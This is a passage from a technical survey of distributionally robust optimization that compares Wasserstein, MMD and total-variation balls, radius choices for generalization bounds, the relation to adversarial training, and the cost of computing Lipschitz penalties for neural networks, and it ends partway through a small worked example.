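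To compare the penalties fairly, we choose a shift we expect and measure it with each distance. We consider two ways the five-point sample could go wrong. In the first, every atom except the one at 1 moves right by 0.01, as if an instrument had drifted. In the second, 0.8 per cent of the mass moves from 0 to 1, as if one record in 125 had been corrupted.

| Measure | Small drift | A few bad records |
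|---|---|---|
| 1-Wasserstein distance | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| MMD, kernel 1 + min(x, y) | 0.040 | 0.008 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel of width 1 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Total variation distance | 0.8 | 0.008 |
| Rise in expected loss | 0.0061 | 0.0080 |

If drift is the concern, a total variation ball is a poor choice. It needs a radius of 0.8 to include a drift of 0.01, and a ball that large also includes distributions with 80 per cent of the data replaced by the worst possible point. The Wasserstein ball covers the same drift with a radius of 0.008. Total variation is better suited to bad records, because its radius is the fraction of the data that may be corrupted, and the range penalty is the right size for that assumption. The Wasserstein radius has to grow with the distance the bad records move, so on an unbounded space no fixed radius covers arbitrary corruption of even 0.8 per cent of the data.

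Where MMD falls between the two depends on the kernel and its width. In MMD, the drift is five times larger than the corruption with the example's kernel, but the two are equal with the Gaussian kernel. As a Gaussian kernel becomes very wide or very narrow, the MMD between any two continuous distributions tends to zero, so an ambiguity set of fixed radius would eventually include nearly all of them.

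The penalties differ again when the data distribution changes on a fine scale. Suppose that the density changes from uniform to 1 + sin(100πx), which has fifty ripples between 0 and 1. The Wasserstein distance is 0.003 and the MMD with the example's kernel is 0.004, but the total variation distance is 0.32. The change moves the expected value of the loss x² by only 0.003, but it raises the expected value of (1 + sin(100πx))/2, a loss that ripples in step with the density, from 0.5 to 0.75. That loss has a slope of up to 157, so its Lipschitz penalty is 0.5 even at a radius of 0.003, which strongly favours a smoother model. The range penalty is the same for both losses. *Hilbert space embeddings and metrics on probability measures* reports a simulation of this kind with a Gaussian and a spline kernel, using 1,000 samples from each distribution, in which the estimated MMD fell towards zero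 as the ripples became finer.

A distance can also be large when the expected loss stays the same. If all the mass of the uniform distribution moves to the point 0.577, the expected value of x² is still 1/3, but the Wasserstein distance is 0.256, about half the maximum, and the total variation distance is 1. Fang and colleagues criticize the classical balls because a radius large enough to include such a harmless change also allows harmful changes of the same size. At a Wasserstein radius of 0.256, the adversary in the example can raise the expected loss from 0.33 to 0.72.

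## How large must the ball be for the bound to cover new data?

If we expect a particular drift or a certain share of bad records, that expectation sets the radius. To guard against overfitting, the radius has to account for the difference between the sample and the distribution that produced it. Call that distribution P₀. Whenever the ball around the sample contains P₀, the adversary is free to choose it, so

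E_P₀[h] ≤ worst-case risk ≤ E_P[h] + ε Θ(h).

If ε is large enough for the ball to contain P₀ with probability 1 − δ, both inequalities hold with at least that probability. Staib and Jegelka state this covering principle for a fixed model. But whether the ball contains P₀ does not depend on the model, so the bounds hold for all models at once, including the one that training selects. This matters because a bound that holds for each model fixed in advance can fail for a model chosen for doing well on the sample.

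For an IPM, the radius must be at least D(P₀, P), the largest sampling error of any test function. A richer test class therefore needs a larger radius.

### The radius for each distance

Under **total variation**, the empirical distribution of a sample of any size is at distance 1 from a continuous P₀, so the ball must have radius r = 1 to contain P₀. The bound then guarantees only that the expected loss is at most sup h. If the data can take only m values, the average distance is at most ½√((m − 1)/n), which is about 0.05 for m = 100 values and n = 10,000 sample points.

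For **MMD**, the sample's mean embedding is an average of n independent bumps. With a Gaussian kernel each bump has norm 1, so the mean squared distance between the embeddings of P and P₀ is at most 1/n, whatever the dimension of the data. A margin for bad luck has to be added. Zeng and Lam (2021), in *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use the radius

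ε = (1 + √(2 log(1/δ))) / √n,

and Staib and Jegelka have a 2 in place of the first 1. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the two radii are 0.034 and 0.044.

Nemmour, Kremer and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Distributionally Robust Nonlinear Chance-Constrained Optimization with Finite-Sample Guarantee*, also give the smaller formula but consider it too conservative in practice. They propose a bootstrap, which draws n points from the sample with replacement and measures the MMD between the redrawn and the original sample. It repeats this many times and takes a high percentile of the measured values, such as the 95th, as the radius. For 100 points from a standard normal distribution, the formula gives 0.34 and the bootstrap 0.11, while a direct comparison with 10,000 fresh points gives 0.10. They print the last two as 0.013 and 0.010 because their algorithm computes the squared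 MMD. The bootstrap is justified only in the limit of large samples, so its smaller radius has no guarantee at n = 100.

For the **1-Wasserstein distance**, the radius shrinks like n^(−1/d) when the dimension d is above 2, by a theorem of Nicolas Fournier and Arnaud Guillin. It shrinks slowly in high dimensions because a few points cannot be close to everything in the space. A ball of radius t in ten dimensions has volume 2.55t¹⁰, so for any placement of 10,000 points in the ten-dimensional unit cube, the average distance from a location in the cube to the nearest point is at least 0.33. Turning the sample into the uniform distribution means moving mass at least that far on average. Halving this lower bound takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much data, or about ten million points.

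| Distance | Radius needed for 10,000 points, uniform on the ten-dimensional cube | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Wasserstein | at least 0.33 | about 1,000 times as much |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.034 is enough with 95 per cent confidence | 4 times as much |
| Total variation | 1 | no amount is enough |

Wasserstein balls also need an assumption about the tails of P₀ if the data space is unbounded. Zeng and Lam assume that exp(‖z‖^a) has a finite mean for some a above 1, and the constants in their radius depend on that mean and on the dimension.

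The MMD radius does not depend on the dimension, but the penalty is the radius times the norm of the loss, and that norm can grow with the dimension. For a Gaussian kernel of width 1 and a loss shaped like a Gaussian bump of width 2, with values between 0 and 1, the norm is 1.23 in one dimension, 7.9 in ten and nearly a billion in a hundred. With a sample of 10,000, the penalty would be 0.04 in one dimension and 0.27 in ten. In a hundred dimensions it would be far larger than 1, the most the loss can be, so the bound would be useless.

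### A guarantee for kernel ridge regression

Staib and Jegelka apply the principle to kernel ridge regression with a Gaussian kernel. They assume that the labels are exactly t(x) for some target t, and that the model f and the target both have norm at most Λ.

By their inequality for products, the norm of the squared error (f − t)² is then at most 4Λ². This norm belongs to a narrower kernel than the one used for f, but the radius is the same for every width. Multiplying the norm by the radius gives the following guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, every such f has an expected squared error on new data that exceeds its training error by at most

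(8Λ²/√n) · (1 + √(log(1/δ)/2)).

The standard bound, which they quote from a textbook by Mehryar Mohri and colleagues, is the same except for a factor of ½ in front of the square root inside the brackets. For n = 10,000, Λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the gap is 0.178 under the DRO bound and 0.129 under the standard one. Much of the difference comes from the radius. Zeng and Lam's smaller radius reduces the DRO gap to 0.138, and makes the DRO bound smaller than the standard one for failure probabilities above about 14 per cent.

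The derivation through DRO can also give a finer bound that uses the norms of f² and t² separately. If the model and the target both have the norms of the target in Staib and Jegelka's experiment, this bound gives a gap of 0.263, compared with 0.308 from the formula above. All these bounds assume labels without noise.

### Covering the losses instead of the distribution

If the ball contains P₀, the bound is valid, but this condition is stronger than necessary. The penalized loss is an upper bound on a model's expected loss whenever the sampling error of h is at most εΘ(h), regardless of the sampling error of other test functions.

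In the ten-dimensional cube, for example, suppose every loss is linear, h(x) = w·x. The sampling error is then w·(m₀ − m), where m₀ and m are the means of P₀ and of the sample, so it is at most ‖w‖ times the distance between the means. The Lipschitz constant of h is ‖w‖, so a radius equal to that distance covers every linear loss. With 10,000 points, the distance is below about 0.012 in 95 per cent of samples, and quadrupling the data halves this figure. A 1-Wasserstein ball of radius 0.012 is far too small to contain P₀, but the Lipschitz penalty still gives a valid bound for these losses.

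The hard part is extending this to nonlinear losses. In *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wu, Li and Mao (2022) obtain a radius of order n^(−1/2) for models that depend on the data through a linear score. Their result covers Wasserstein balls of every order and objectives other than the expected loss, such as the mean of the worst losses. They also report that Rui Gao had reached the same rate without requiring a linear score, for balls of order 1 and 2 and mostly for expected losses.

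According to Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), Gao's bounds contain extra error terms that vanish only if the radius does. *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* removes these terms for balls of order 2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the worst-case risk around the sample is at least the expected loss under P₀ for every loss in the class, and the radius only has to be of order n^(−1/2).

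For a small radius ε, the worst-case expected loss over an order-2 Wasserstein ball exceeds the sample average by about ε times the root-mean-square gradient of the loss. The sampling error of that average is of order n^(−1/2), which suggests that a radius of the same order is enough, provided that no loss in the class has a gradient close to zero almost everywhere. Azizian and colleagues make this assumption explicitly. It excludes a regression model that predicts noiseless labels perfectly, because the gradient of the squared error is then zero wherever there are data.

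The proof starts from transport duality, in which a multiplier λ penalizes the adversary for moving mass. For a fixed λ, the dual objective contains an ordinary average over the sample, which converges at the rate n^(−1/2) in any dimension. A sampling error in this average has the same effect as reducing the squared radius by the error divided by λ, so the argument would fail if the optimal λ were close to zero. Most of the proof is devoted to showing that the optimal λ is at least of order 1/ε.

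The result also covers some distribution shift. If ε is the radius used and εₙ is of order n^(−1/2), the bound holds for every distribution within √(ε(ε − εₙ)) of P₀. With ε = 0.2 and εₙ = 0.05, this distance is about 0.173.

The theorem also requires the radius to be somewhat below half of a critical radius. At the critical radius, the adversary can move all of P₀ to the maximum of some loss in the class, so the worst-case risk of that loss no longer depends on the data. For the single loss h(x) = x with uniform data on [0, 1], the critical radius is about 0.41 under the paper's convention of multiplying the squared distance by ½.

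The theorem requires a compact, convex data space and losses with Lipschitz gradients. Networks with bounded weights and a smooth activation function qualify, but networks with the common ReLU activation do not, because ReLU has a kink. The lower limit on the radius is known only up to a constant, and Azizian and colleagues end by calling for a principled way to choose the radius in practice.

### Comparing the trained model with the best one

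The guarantees so far bound the loss of whichever model we choose. Zeng and Lam ask how much worse that model is than the best one in the class. Let ĥ be the loss of the trained model and h₀ the loss of the model that does best under P₀. If the ball contains P₀ and training minimizes the penalized loss, then

E_P₀[ĥ] ≤ E_P[ĥ] + εΘ(ĥ) ≤ E_P[h₀] + εΘ(h₀) ≤ E_P₀[h₀] + 2εΘ(h₀).

The first step uses the covering principle. The second holds because the training objective is no higher at ĥ than at h₀, and the third because the sampling error of h₀ is at most εΘ(h₀). Zeng and Lam apply the same three steps to the exact worst-case risk.

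The right side of the bound contains only the best model's loss. With a Gaussian kernel, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the trained model is worse than the best one by at most 0.069‖h₀‖, even if other models in the class have losses with enormous or infinite norms. The first step of the proof relies on the penalty, which ordinary training lacks. The usual proof for ordinary training therefore bounds the sampling error of every model in the class, since training might select any of them for fitting the sample by luck. The penalty raises the training objective of a rough model even when it fits the sample by luck. Staib and Jegelka's guarantee is weaker in this respect because it depends on the largest norm in the class.

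Zeng and Lam note that the radius still contains a bound over the class of test functions. If the model class is small compared with the set of functions whose norm is at most ‖h₀‖, the usual bound for ordinary training is better. Enlarging the model class can also change which model is best, and therefore the norm on the right-hand side of the bound. If h₀ lies outside the RKHS, as it does for many common losses, they approximate it by functions inside the RKHS, and for a Gaussian kernel the resulting bound falls only like a power of log n. For a 1-Wasserstein ball, the excess is at most 2ε times the Lipschitz constant of h₀, but the radius ε shrinks slowly, at the rate n^(−1/d).

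In their experiment, the learner chooses a vector θ in five dimensions, and the loss is ½‖θ − v‖² + z·(θ − v), where v is known and z is random noise with mean zero. The best choice is θ = v, whose loss is zero for every z. That loss function therefore has zero norm, so the bound predicts no excess once the ball contains P₀. With 50 sample points and noise between −1 and 1, the excess dropped to about 10⁻¹⁹, zero up to rounding, for radii from 0.5 to 1. The formula gives a radius of 0.49 for δ = 0.05. With 200 points and noise a hundred times larger, ordinary training had an excess on the order of 10, while MMD DRO stayed below 10⁻²⁰.

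However, the example strongly favours cautious methods. Every θ other than v has a positive loss for some z, so a learner who ignored the sample and minimized the largest possible loss would also choose v. The experiment confirms the theorem but is weak evidence that MMD DRO beats ordinary training on problems where the best model still makes errors.

### Using the losses themselves as test functions

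If only the sampling errors of the losses matter, the test class can consist of those losses alone. Fang and colleagues used this approach for the targeted sets they proposed in July 2026. Besides the bound on the second moment, the only condition is that no decision's expected loss may exceed its sample average by more than ε. This condition is one-sided because distributions that lower the expected losses do no harm.

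There are infinitely many decisions, so the method draws M of them at random and imposes the condition only on these. Using fewer conditions makes the set larger and the result more cautious, and the resulting error shrinks roughly as M^(−1/2). In a test with 5, 25 and 100 dimensions, 500 random decisions brought the solution to within about one per cent of the optimum.

The required radius follows from a bound on the sampling error of a single loss, extended to all decisions by covering the decision space with a fine grid. It is of order n^(−1/2) up to logarithms, a rate that does not depend on the dimension of the data, but it grows with the number of parameters being chosen. Suppose that the losses lie between 0 and 1, the parameter vector has length at most 1, and the loss changes by at most 1 per unit change in the parameters. With 10,000 independent data points and δ = 0.05, the formula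 gives a radius of 0.073 for ten parameters and 0.54 for a thousand. Beyond about 3,600 parameters, the radius exceeds 1 and the guarantee is vacuous. A linear model has more parameters when it has more inputs, so its radius still grows with the dimension of the data, roughly as the square root.

One advantage is that any estimate of the expected loss with a known error bound can replace the sample average. Fang and colleagues derive radii for heavy-tailed losses, for data from a Markov chain, for samples with missing outcomes and for samples with outliers.

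The covering principle adds little here because, apart from the moment condition, the set contains P₀ exactly when every model's expected loss is at most its training loss plus ε. This inequality is already the guarantee we wanted, and it holds for ordinary training too. Their bound on the excess loss over the best decision also has the same rate as for ordinary training, up to logarithmic factors.

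The simple bound also fails to regularize, because Θ is at most 1 for every model and the bound therefore adds the same ε to each. Any regularization has to come from the exact worst case. Their dual problem for it again minimizes an objective over functions that lie above the loss. Such a function may now be a constant plus a weighted sum of candidate losses with non-negative weights (and a quadratic term for the moment bound), and the penalty is ε times the total weight. Giving weight 1 to the model's own loss recovers the simple bound. The exact worst case is lower than this bound if another combination above the loss gives a smaller dual objective.

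A small ordering problem shows that this can change the decision. Demand lies between 0 and 1, and ordering x when demand is y costs |x − y|. In the sample, demand is 0 in 60 per cent of cases and 1 in 40 per cent. Ordering nothing costs 0.4 on average and ordering ½ costs 0.5, so ordinary training gives an order of 0. Suppose ε = 0.15 and the moment bound is too loose to matter. The adversary can then raise the average cost of ordering nothing to 0.55 by making high demand more common. The average cost of ordering ½ stays at 0.5, because the constant ½ is an upper bound on its loss and constants carry no penalty. The robust order is ½ for every ε above 0.1.

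An exact 1-Wasserstein worst case of the same radius gives the same costs in this example, so the hedge comes from the limits on demand, not the new test class. If demand has no upper limit, the Wasserstein penalty is the same for every order quantity, so the robust and ordinary solutions are the same. Fang and colleagues therefore compare their method with an order-2 Wasserstein ball in their ordering experiment.

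That experiment had three products, with a cost of 1 for each unit of unmet demand and 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 for each unsold unit. The objective was the mean of the worst 5 per cent of costs. Demand came from four families of distributions, from a truncated normal to the heavy-tailed Pareto. The samples had between 10 and 150 points. Over 50 trials, each tested on 10,000 new points, the targeted method had the lowest average cost in all four families. Its lead was clearest when the tails were heavy. With log-normal demand, the three methods were close for one product, and the targeted method's lead grew with three and five products.

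The other experiment was linear regression with outliers. In a fifth of the sample, Fang and colleagues multiplied the inputs by 10 and the labels by −100, then added 0.1 to the labels. Fitting only these corrupted points would give weights about −10 times the true ones. The targeted method replaced the sample average with a median of means, which splits the sample into blocks, averages the loss within each block and takes the median of those averages. Their theory suggests 36 blocks. A training set of 80 points contains about 16 corrupted ones, each of which can spoil only one block, so most of the 36 averages remain clean.

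With samples of 10 to 100 points, the standard Wasserstein method hardly improved as data were added, because its ball was centred on the corrupted sample. An outlier-robust Wasserstein method did reasonably well with few inputs but lost its advantage as the number of inputs rose. With 50 inputs, the targeted method was clearly the best. Varying the factor of 10 between 5 and 20, with 50 points and 10 inputs, hardly changed the targeted method's error. The outlier-robust method did worst at moderate values of the factor, where the outliers did damage but were not far enough away for the method to recognize them.

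Neither experiment tests the theoretical radius on its own, because Fang and colleagues chose the radius of every robust method on held-out data. In the regression they also changed both the set of distributions and the estimate at its centre. They did not include a learner that only minimizes the median of means, so the median may account for much of the improvement.

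## How is the Wasserstein penalty related to adversarial training?

An attacker can often make an image classifier give the wrong answer by adding noise too faint for a person to notice. Adversarial training prepares a model for such attacks by minimizing the loss on perturbed inputs,

average over the sample of sup { h(x + v, y) : ‖v‖ ≤ ε }.

Adversarial training minimizes the average loss after each input moves to the point within a distance ε where the loss is highest, with its label unchanged. We call this average the adversarial risk. A 1-Wasserstein adversary with radius ε only has to keep the average distance within ε, so it can leave most points in place and move a few a long way. It can also split the mass of one sample point and move the parts to different places. To compare the two adversaries fairly, we also forbid the Wasserstein adversary from changing labels.

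### The chain of inequalities

If no point moves further than ε, the average distance is at most ε too. The perturbed sample therefore lies in the Wasserstein ball, and

adversarial risk ≤ worst-case risk over the ball ≤ E_P[h] + ε Lip(h).

The second inequality is the simple bound, which therefore limits the adversarial risk too, whatever method the attacker uses to find the perturbations.

Theorem 2 of Cranko and colleagues places a third quantity between the adversarial risk and the worst-case risk. It is the largest expected loss an adversary can cause by giving each point z its own budget g(z), with the budgets averaging at most ε, and moving each point to the worst place within its budget. This adversary does at least as well as the one in adversarial training, because it can set every budget to ε. It does no better than the Wasserstein adversary, because the moved points form a distribution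 within Wasserstein distance ε of P.

By the same theorem, the average-budget adversary does exactly as well as the Wasserstein adversary when the loss is continuous and P is concentrated on a compact set and gives zero probability to every single point. The last condition makes up for the average-budget adversary's only limitation, that it cannot split a point. With no mass concentrated at any point, it can move any share of the total mass by choosing which points to move. The proof uses Aldo Pratelli's theorem that plans sending each point to a single destination can come as close as we like to the lowest transport cost.

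Cranko and colleagues remark that a finite sample satisfies the compactness condition, but the equality does not cover the distributions we train on, because every point of a finite sample carries mass. Even where the equality holds, it concerns an average budget and does not make the worst-case risk equal to the adversarial risk.

### A tight penalty far from adversarial training

Suppose a linear classifier with logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) has margin m = 2 at every sample point, and ε‖w‖∗ = 0.5. The training loss is 0.127. Adversarial training lowers every margin to 1.5, which raises the loss to 0.201, an increase of 0.074. The Lipschitz penalty adds 0.5, nearly seven times as much.

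The Wasserstein penalty is tight if the inputs are unbounded. The logistic loss is convex, so an adversary limited only in the average distance it moves the data does best by moving as little probability mass as possible, as far as that limit allows.

| Adversary | What moves | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | every margin falls by 0.5 | 0.074 |
| Average budget, 10 sample points | one margin falls by 5 | 0.292 |
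| Average budget, 100 sample points | one margin falls by 50 | 0.479 |
| 1-Wasserstein | a vanishing share of the mass, ever further | approaches 0.5 |

With a finite sample, the average-budget adversary is weaker than the Wasserstein adversary because it cannot move less than one whole sample point. Most of its difference from adversarial training comes from being able to concentrate its budget. With 100 points, it reaches 0.479 by moving one input 100 times as far as adversarial training would allow.

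The two objectives can also have opposite effects on the size of the weights. Multiplying the weights in this example by s makes the margins 2s and the adversarial loss log(1 + e^(−1.5s)). This loss keeps falling as s grows, because no allowed perturbation can make a prediction wrong, so adversarial training would enlarge the weights without limit. The Lipschitz objective becomes log(1 + e^(−2s)) + 0.5s, which is lowest at s = 0.55, so minimizing it would cut the weights almost in half.

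### The test on random classifiers

The simulation by Cranko and colleagues with 100 random classifiers, mentioned earlier, tests the whole chain. Each classifier combines 100 Gaussian bumps, centred on MNIST images of handwritten digits, with random weights between −2 and 2. The width of the bumps is the median distance between images. One version allows perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 3, and the other allows each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

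Cranko and colleagues plotted each classifier as a dot, with its adversarial risk on the horizontal axis and its training loss plus the Lipschitz penalty on the vertical axis. They computed the adversarial risk by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves an input in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the allowed region. With exact values, no dot could lie below the diagonal. The dots lie close to the diagonal in both plots, so for these functions all the inequalities in the chain are nearly equalities. The researchers conclude that the bounds are "tight in practice".

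Both coordinates are estimates. The attack can miss the worst perturbation, which would make the gap look larger than it is. The search for the steepest slope is local, so it can miss the steepest point, which would make the gap look smaller.

The bigger problem is that the design favours a small gap. A Gaussian bump is steepest one width from its centre, and with this choice of width a typical image lies about that far from most of the centres. The function therefore tends to be steep at the data, and a small step from any image can change it at a rate that is a large fraction of the Lipschitz constant. Training, by contrast, lowers the loss at the sample points, and losses such as the logistic loss are nearly flat where they are low, so the steepest slopes end up elsewhere. In the logistic example, the slope at margin 2 is 0.12 of the maximum. The simulation includes no trained models,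 so it is weak evidence about them.

### The ball that matches adversarial training exactly

The Wasserstein distance of infinite order depends on the furthest distance any mass moves, rather than the average. Two distributions are within ε of each other if some transport plan moves no mass further than ε. Kuhn and colleagues prove that the worst-case risk over a ball in this distance equals the adversarial risk. Any mass that starts at a sample point ends within ε of it, so its loss cannot exceed the highest loss in that neighbourhood. The adversary reaches this limit by moving all the mass to the point where the loss is highest. Splitting the mass does not help, because the same limit of ε applies to every part of it.

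*Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues, 2024) lists six papers that contain a version of this result, the earliest by Staib and Jegelka in 2017. *Adversarial flows* (2024) states it with a transport distance that is infinite whenever a label changes.

Cranko and colleagues left the infinite-order ball out of their comparison, calling it "a much more exotic object" whose relation to the other results is not obvious. But the relation is simple. An average is never larger than a maximum, so the infinite-order ball lies inside the 1-Wasserstein ball of the same radius, which gives the first inequality in the chain. For a small radius and a smooth loss, the adversarial risk exceeds the training loss by about ε times the average gradient norm over the sample, whereas the order-1 penalty uses the largest gradient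 norm.

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) uses the equality to defend against poisoned training data. If someone has moved every training input by at most ε, the clean data lie in the infinite-order Wasserstein ball around the poisoned data. The adversarial risk on the poisoned data therefore bounds the ordinary risk on the clean data from above.

An infinite-order ball, however, protects poorly against sampling error. Suppose half of the true distribution lies at 0 and half at 1, and a sample of 100 has 51 points at 0 and 49 at 1. Turning the sample into the true distribution means moving one per cent of the mass from 0 to 1, so the 1-Wasserstein distance is 0.01 but the infinite-order distance is 1. An infinite-order ball around the sample therefore needs a radius of at least 1 to contain the true distribution. In robust overfitting, a model withstands attacks on its training data much better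 than attacks on new data. Selvi and colleagues give the need for very large radii as one reason why training against stronger perturbations does not cure this problem.

They instead use the infinite-order ball for attacks and a 1-Wasserstein ball for sampling error. If the attacker may move inputs by α, the adversarial logistic loss at margin m is log(1 + exp(α‖w‖∗ − m)). This loss is still convex and has Lipschitz constant ‖w‖∗, so with fixed labels the second ball adds exactly ε‖w‖∗. With α‖w‖∗ = 0.5 and ε‖w‖∗ = 0.05, the loss at margin 2 becomes 0.201 + 0.05 = 0.251. To make the second ball less conservative, they keep only the distributions that are also close to an auxiliary dataset, such as synthetic data. This makes the exact problem NP-hard, so they solve a convex relaxation.

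Two papers handle sampling error by reweighting the sample. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds that Wasserstein DRO also suffers from robust overfitting, and adds a Kullback–Leibler term to the ambiguity set. *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Ebrahimi, 2025) lets the adversary reweight the sample and then move the points, and penalizes both changes. In the example with 51 and 49 points, a tiny reweighting restores the true proportions without moving any mass. This adversary also puts more weight on the inputs that are easiest to attack, which adversarial training cannot do because it gives every input the same weight.

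### Orders between 1 and infinity

For linear regression with squared error, a paper from September 2026 describes everything between adversarial training and the square-root lasso in one formula. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, give each sample point i a budget tᵢ and prove that for every order p from 2 to infinity,

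worst-case risk = max over budgets of the average of ( |eᵢ| + tᵢ‖w‖∗ )²,

where eᵢ is the residual and the average of tᵢᵖ may not exceed εᵖ. At p = ∞ every budget is ε. Unlike the equality in Cranko and colleagues' theorem, this one holds for a finite sample, because with squared error and p of at least 2 the adversary gains nothing by splitting a point.

Take the earlier regression example, with residuals 2, 0, 0 and 0, ‖w‖∗ = 2 and ε = 0.1. The training error is 1.

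| Order of the ball | How far the inputs move | Worst-case mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a tiny share of the mass, without limit | infinite |
| 2 | the first by 0.2, the others not at all | 1.44 |
| 4 | the first by 0.14, the others by 0.05 | 1.31 |
| ∞ (adversarial training) | all by 0.1 | 1.24 |

A higher Wasserstein order forces the adversary to spread its movement more evenly. In the logistic example, where every point has margin 2, spreading the movement evenly is already optimal at order 2, so every order from 2 upwards gives the same gain of 0.074. The adversary can gain more by moving a small amount of mass very far only if the order is below 2.

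Stefansson and colleagues also show that the choice of order has little effect on the statistical guarantees. For every order from 2 to infinity, with a suitable radius, the prediction error at the sample inputs falls at least as fast as n^(−1/2), and like 1/n under further conditions on the inputs and the sparsity of the true weights. The required radius is a ratio with the noise in both numerator and denominator, so it stays the same if the noise doubles. This property was already known for the square-root lasso and for adversarial training.

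In deep networks, the Wasserstein order changes which images the attacker perturbs. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, train against an order-2 adversary, which for a small radius moves each image in proportion to its gradient norm. Their attack loss is flat for images the network already gets wrong, so the adversary uses its budget on the others. The shared budget complicates training because how far one image should move depends on the gradients at all the others. Bai and colleagues therefore keep a running estimate of the root-mean-square gradient norm, computed from a tenth of the training set at a time, and use it to set the budget for each batch. They use the method to fine-tune networks that already resist ordinary attacks.

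### A fixed price per unit of movement

A fixed price avoids the shared budget altogether. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, fix the price in the transport duality formula at a number γ and minimize only the

average of sup over z′ of ( h(z′) − γ c(z′, z) ),

where c is the cost of moving a point, usually based on the squared distance. Each point then has its own separate problem. At every training step, the algorithm draws a data point, moves it uphill on the loss minus the movement charge, and updates the model on the result. This takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about as long as other forms of adversarial training. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes this kind of penalized objective as a common practical variant of Wasserstein DRO.

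A large enough penalty weight γ also makes the worst perturbation easy to find. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the loss gradient with respect to the input, and let the transport cost be half the squared distance. If γ is larger than L, subtracting the penalty turns even a loss with many peaks into a strongly concave function with a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly. This guarantee requires a smooth network. Sinha and colleagues show that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard with ReLU activations. The guarantee also covers only small to moderate perturbations, since a large γ keeps the perturbed inputs close to the data.

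In the logistic example, we can compare the adversary's moves with those of adversarial training. Let ‖w‖∗ = 1, so that a move of length d lowers the margin by at most d, and let the transport cost be half the squared Euclidean distance. Then L = 0.25, and with a multiplier of 0.365 on the transport cost, the adversary moves a point with margin 2 by 0.5.

| Margin before the move | Distance in adversarial training | Distance at a price of 0.365 |
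|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.54 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

An adversary that faces a fixed penalty per unit of squared distance mainly moves points near the decision boundary and barely moves those the model classifies confidently. For a fixed model, it is an order-2 Wasserstein adversary whose budget is the average squared distance it moves the points.

The multiplier γ also gives a certificate for other radii. If the average transport cost is at most ρ, the worst-case risk is at most the average above plus γρ. When all points have margin 2 and γ = 0.365, that average is 0.156. For a radius of 1 (ρ = 0.5), the certificate is 0.156 + 0.365 × 0.5 = 0.338, while the true worst-case risk is 0.313. The certificate is exact at a radius of 0.5.

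The method fixes the penalty coefficient, so the radius cannot be chosen in advance. *Adversarially Robust Kernel Smoothing* (Zhu, Nemmour and colleagues, 2022) calls this a Lagrangian relaxation, and Bai and colleagues warn that a given coefficient need not be close to optimal for a given radius. The radius can also change greatly during training. If the weights in the example double and the margin stays at 2, the same coefficient of 0.365 lets the adversary move each point by 5.5 instead of 0.5. L also rises from 0.25 to 1, so the coefficient is too low to guarantee that the adversary's objective has a single peak.

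## What is trained in practice when the penalty cannot be computed?

For a linear model, the Wasserstein penalty is a norm of the weights, which takes one line of code. A neural network has no such formula, since its Lipschitz constant is NP-hard to compute and the RKHS norm of its loss has no usable expression. People who train networks therefore use a substitute for the true penalty Θ(h). If the substitute is an upper bound on Θ(h), the training loss plus ε times the substitute still bounds the worst-case risk, though often very loosely. A lower estimate gives no such guarantee for new distributions, because the total may fall below the worst-case risk.

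### The cost of an exact answer

A ReLU network is built from units that output max(0, a), where a is a weighted sum of their inputs. The network's function is made of linear pieces, and its Lipschitz constant is the slope of the steepest piece. We could in principle find this constant by listing the pieces and comparing their slopes, but a network with one layer of 100 hidden units can have up to 5,051 pieces with two inputs and about 19 trillion with ten.

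Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that a network's exact Euclidean Lipschitz constant is NP-hard to compute even with a single hidden layer. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, extend this to every p-norm. They also show that listing the network's linear pieces is essentially the fastest exact method, under a standard assumption called the exponential time hypothesis. With two hidden layers, it is already NP-hard to approximate the Lipschitz constant within any fixed factor. Under the same hypothesis, *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) rules out even efficient methods whose error factor grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. Froese and colleagues found one exception: if a network's weights force its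 output to be convex in the input, an efficient algorithm can compute the constant for the 1-norm.

Going from a bound on the network to a bound on its loss is comparatively easy. If labels are fixed, the Lipschitz constant of h is at most the network's Lipschitz constant times the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the network's scores. The latter is 1 for the logistic loss and √2 for cross-entropy with several classes.

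For the MMD penalty, a loss with kinks has infinite norm under a Gaussian kernel, as we saw earlier, so a ReLU network needs another kernel. *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks* (Bietti, Mialon and colleagues, 2018) uses a multilayer kernel whose RKHS contains convolutional networks, provided that a smooth approximation replaces each ReLU. But this kernel is intractable to evaluate, so the usual formula for the norm can't be used in practice.

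### Both kinds of substitute on a small network

Suppose the data point is a single number x and the loss is itself a two-layer network,

h(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1).

Suppose the loss, as a function of x, is 0 up to x = 0, rises linearly to 1 at x = 1 and stays there, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. If half the sample is at −1 and half at 2, the training loss is 0.5.

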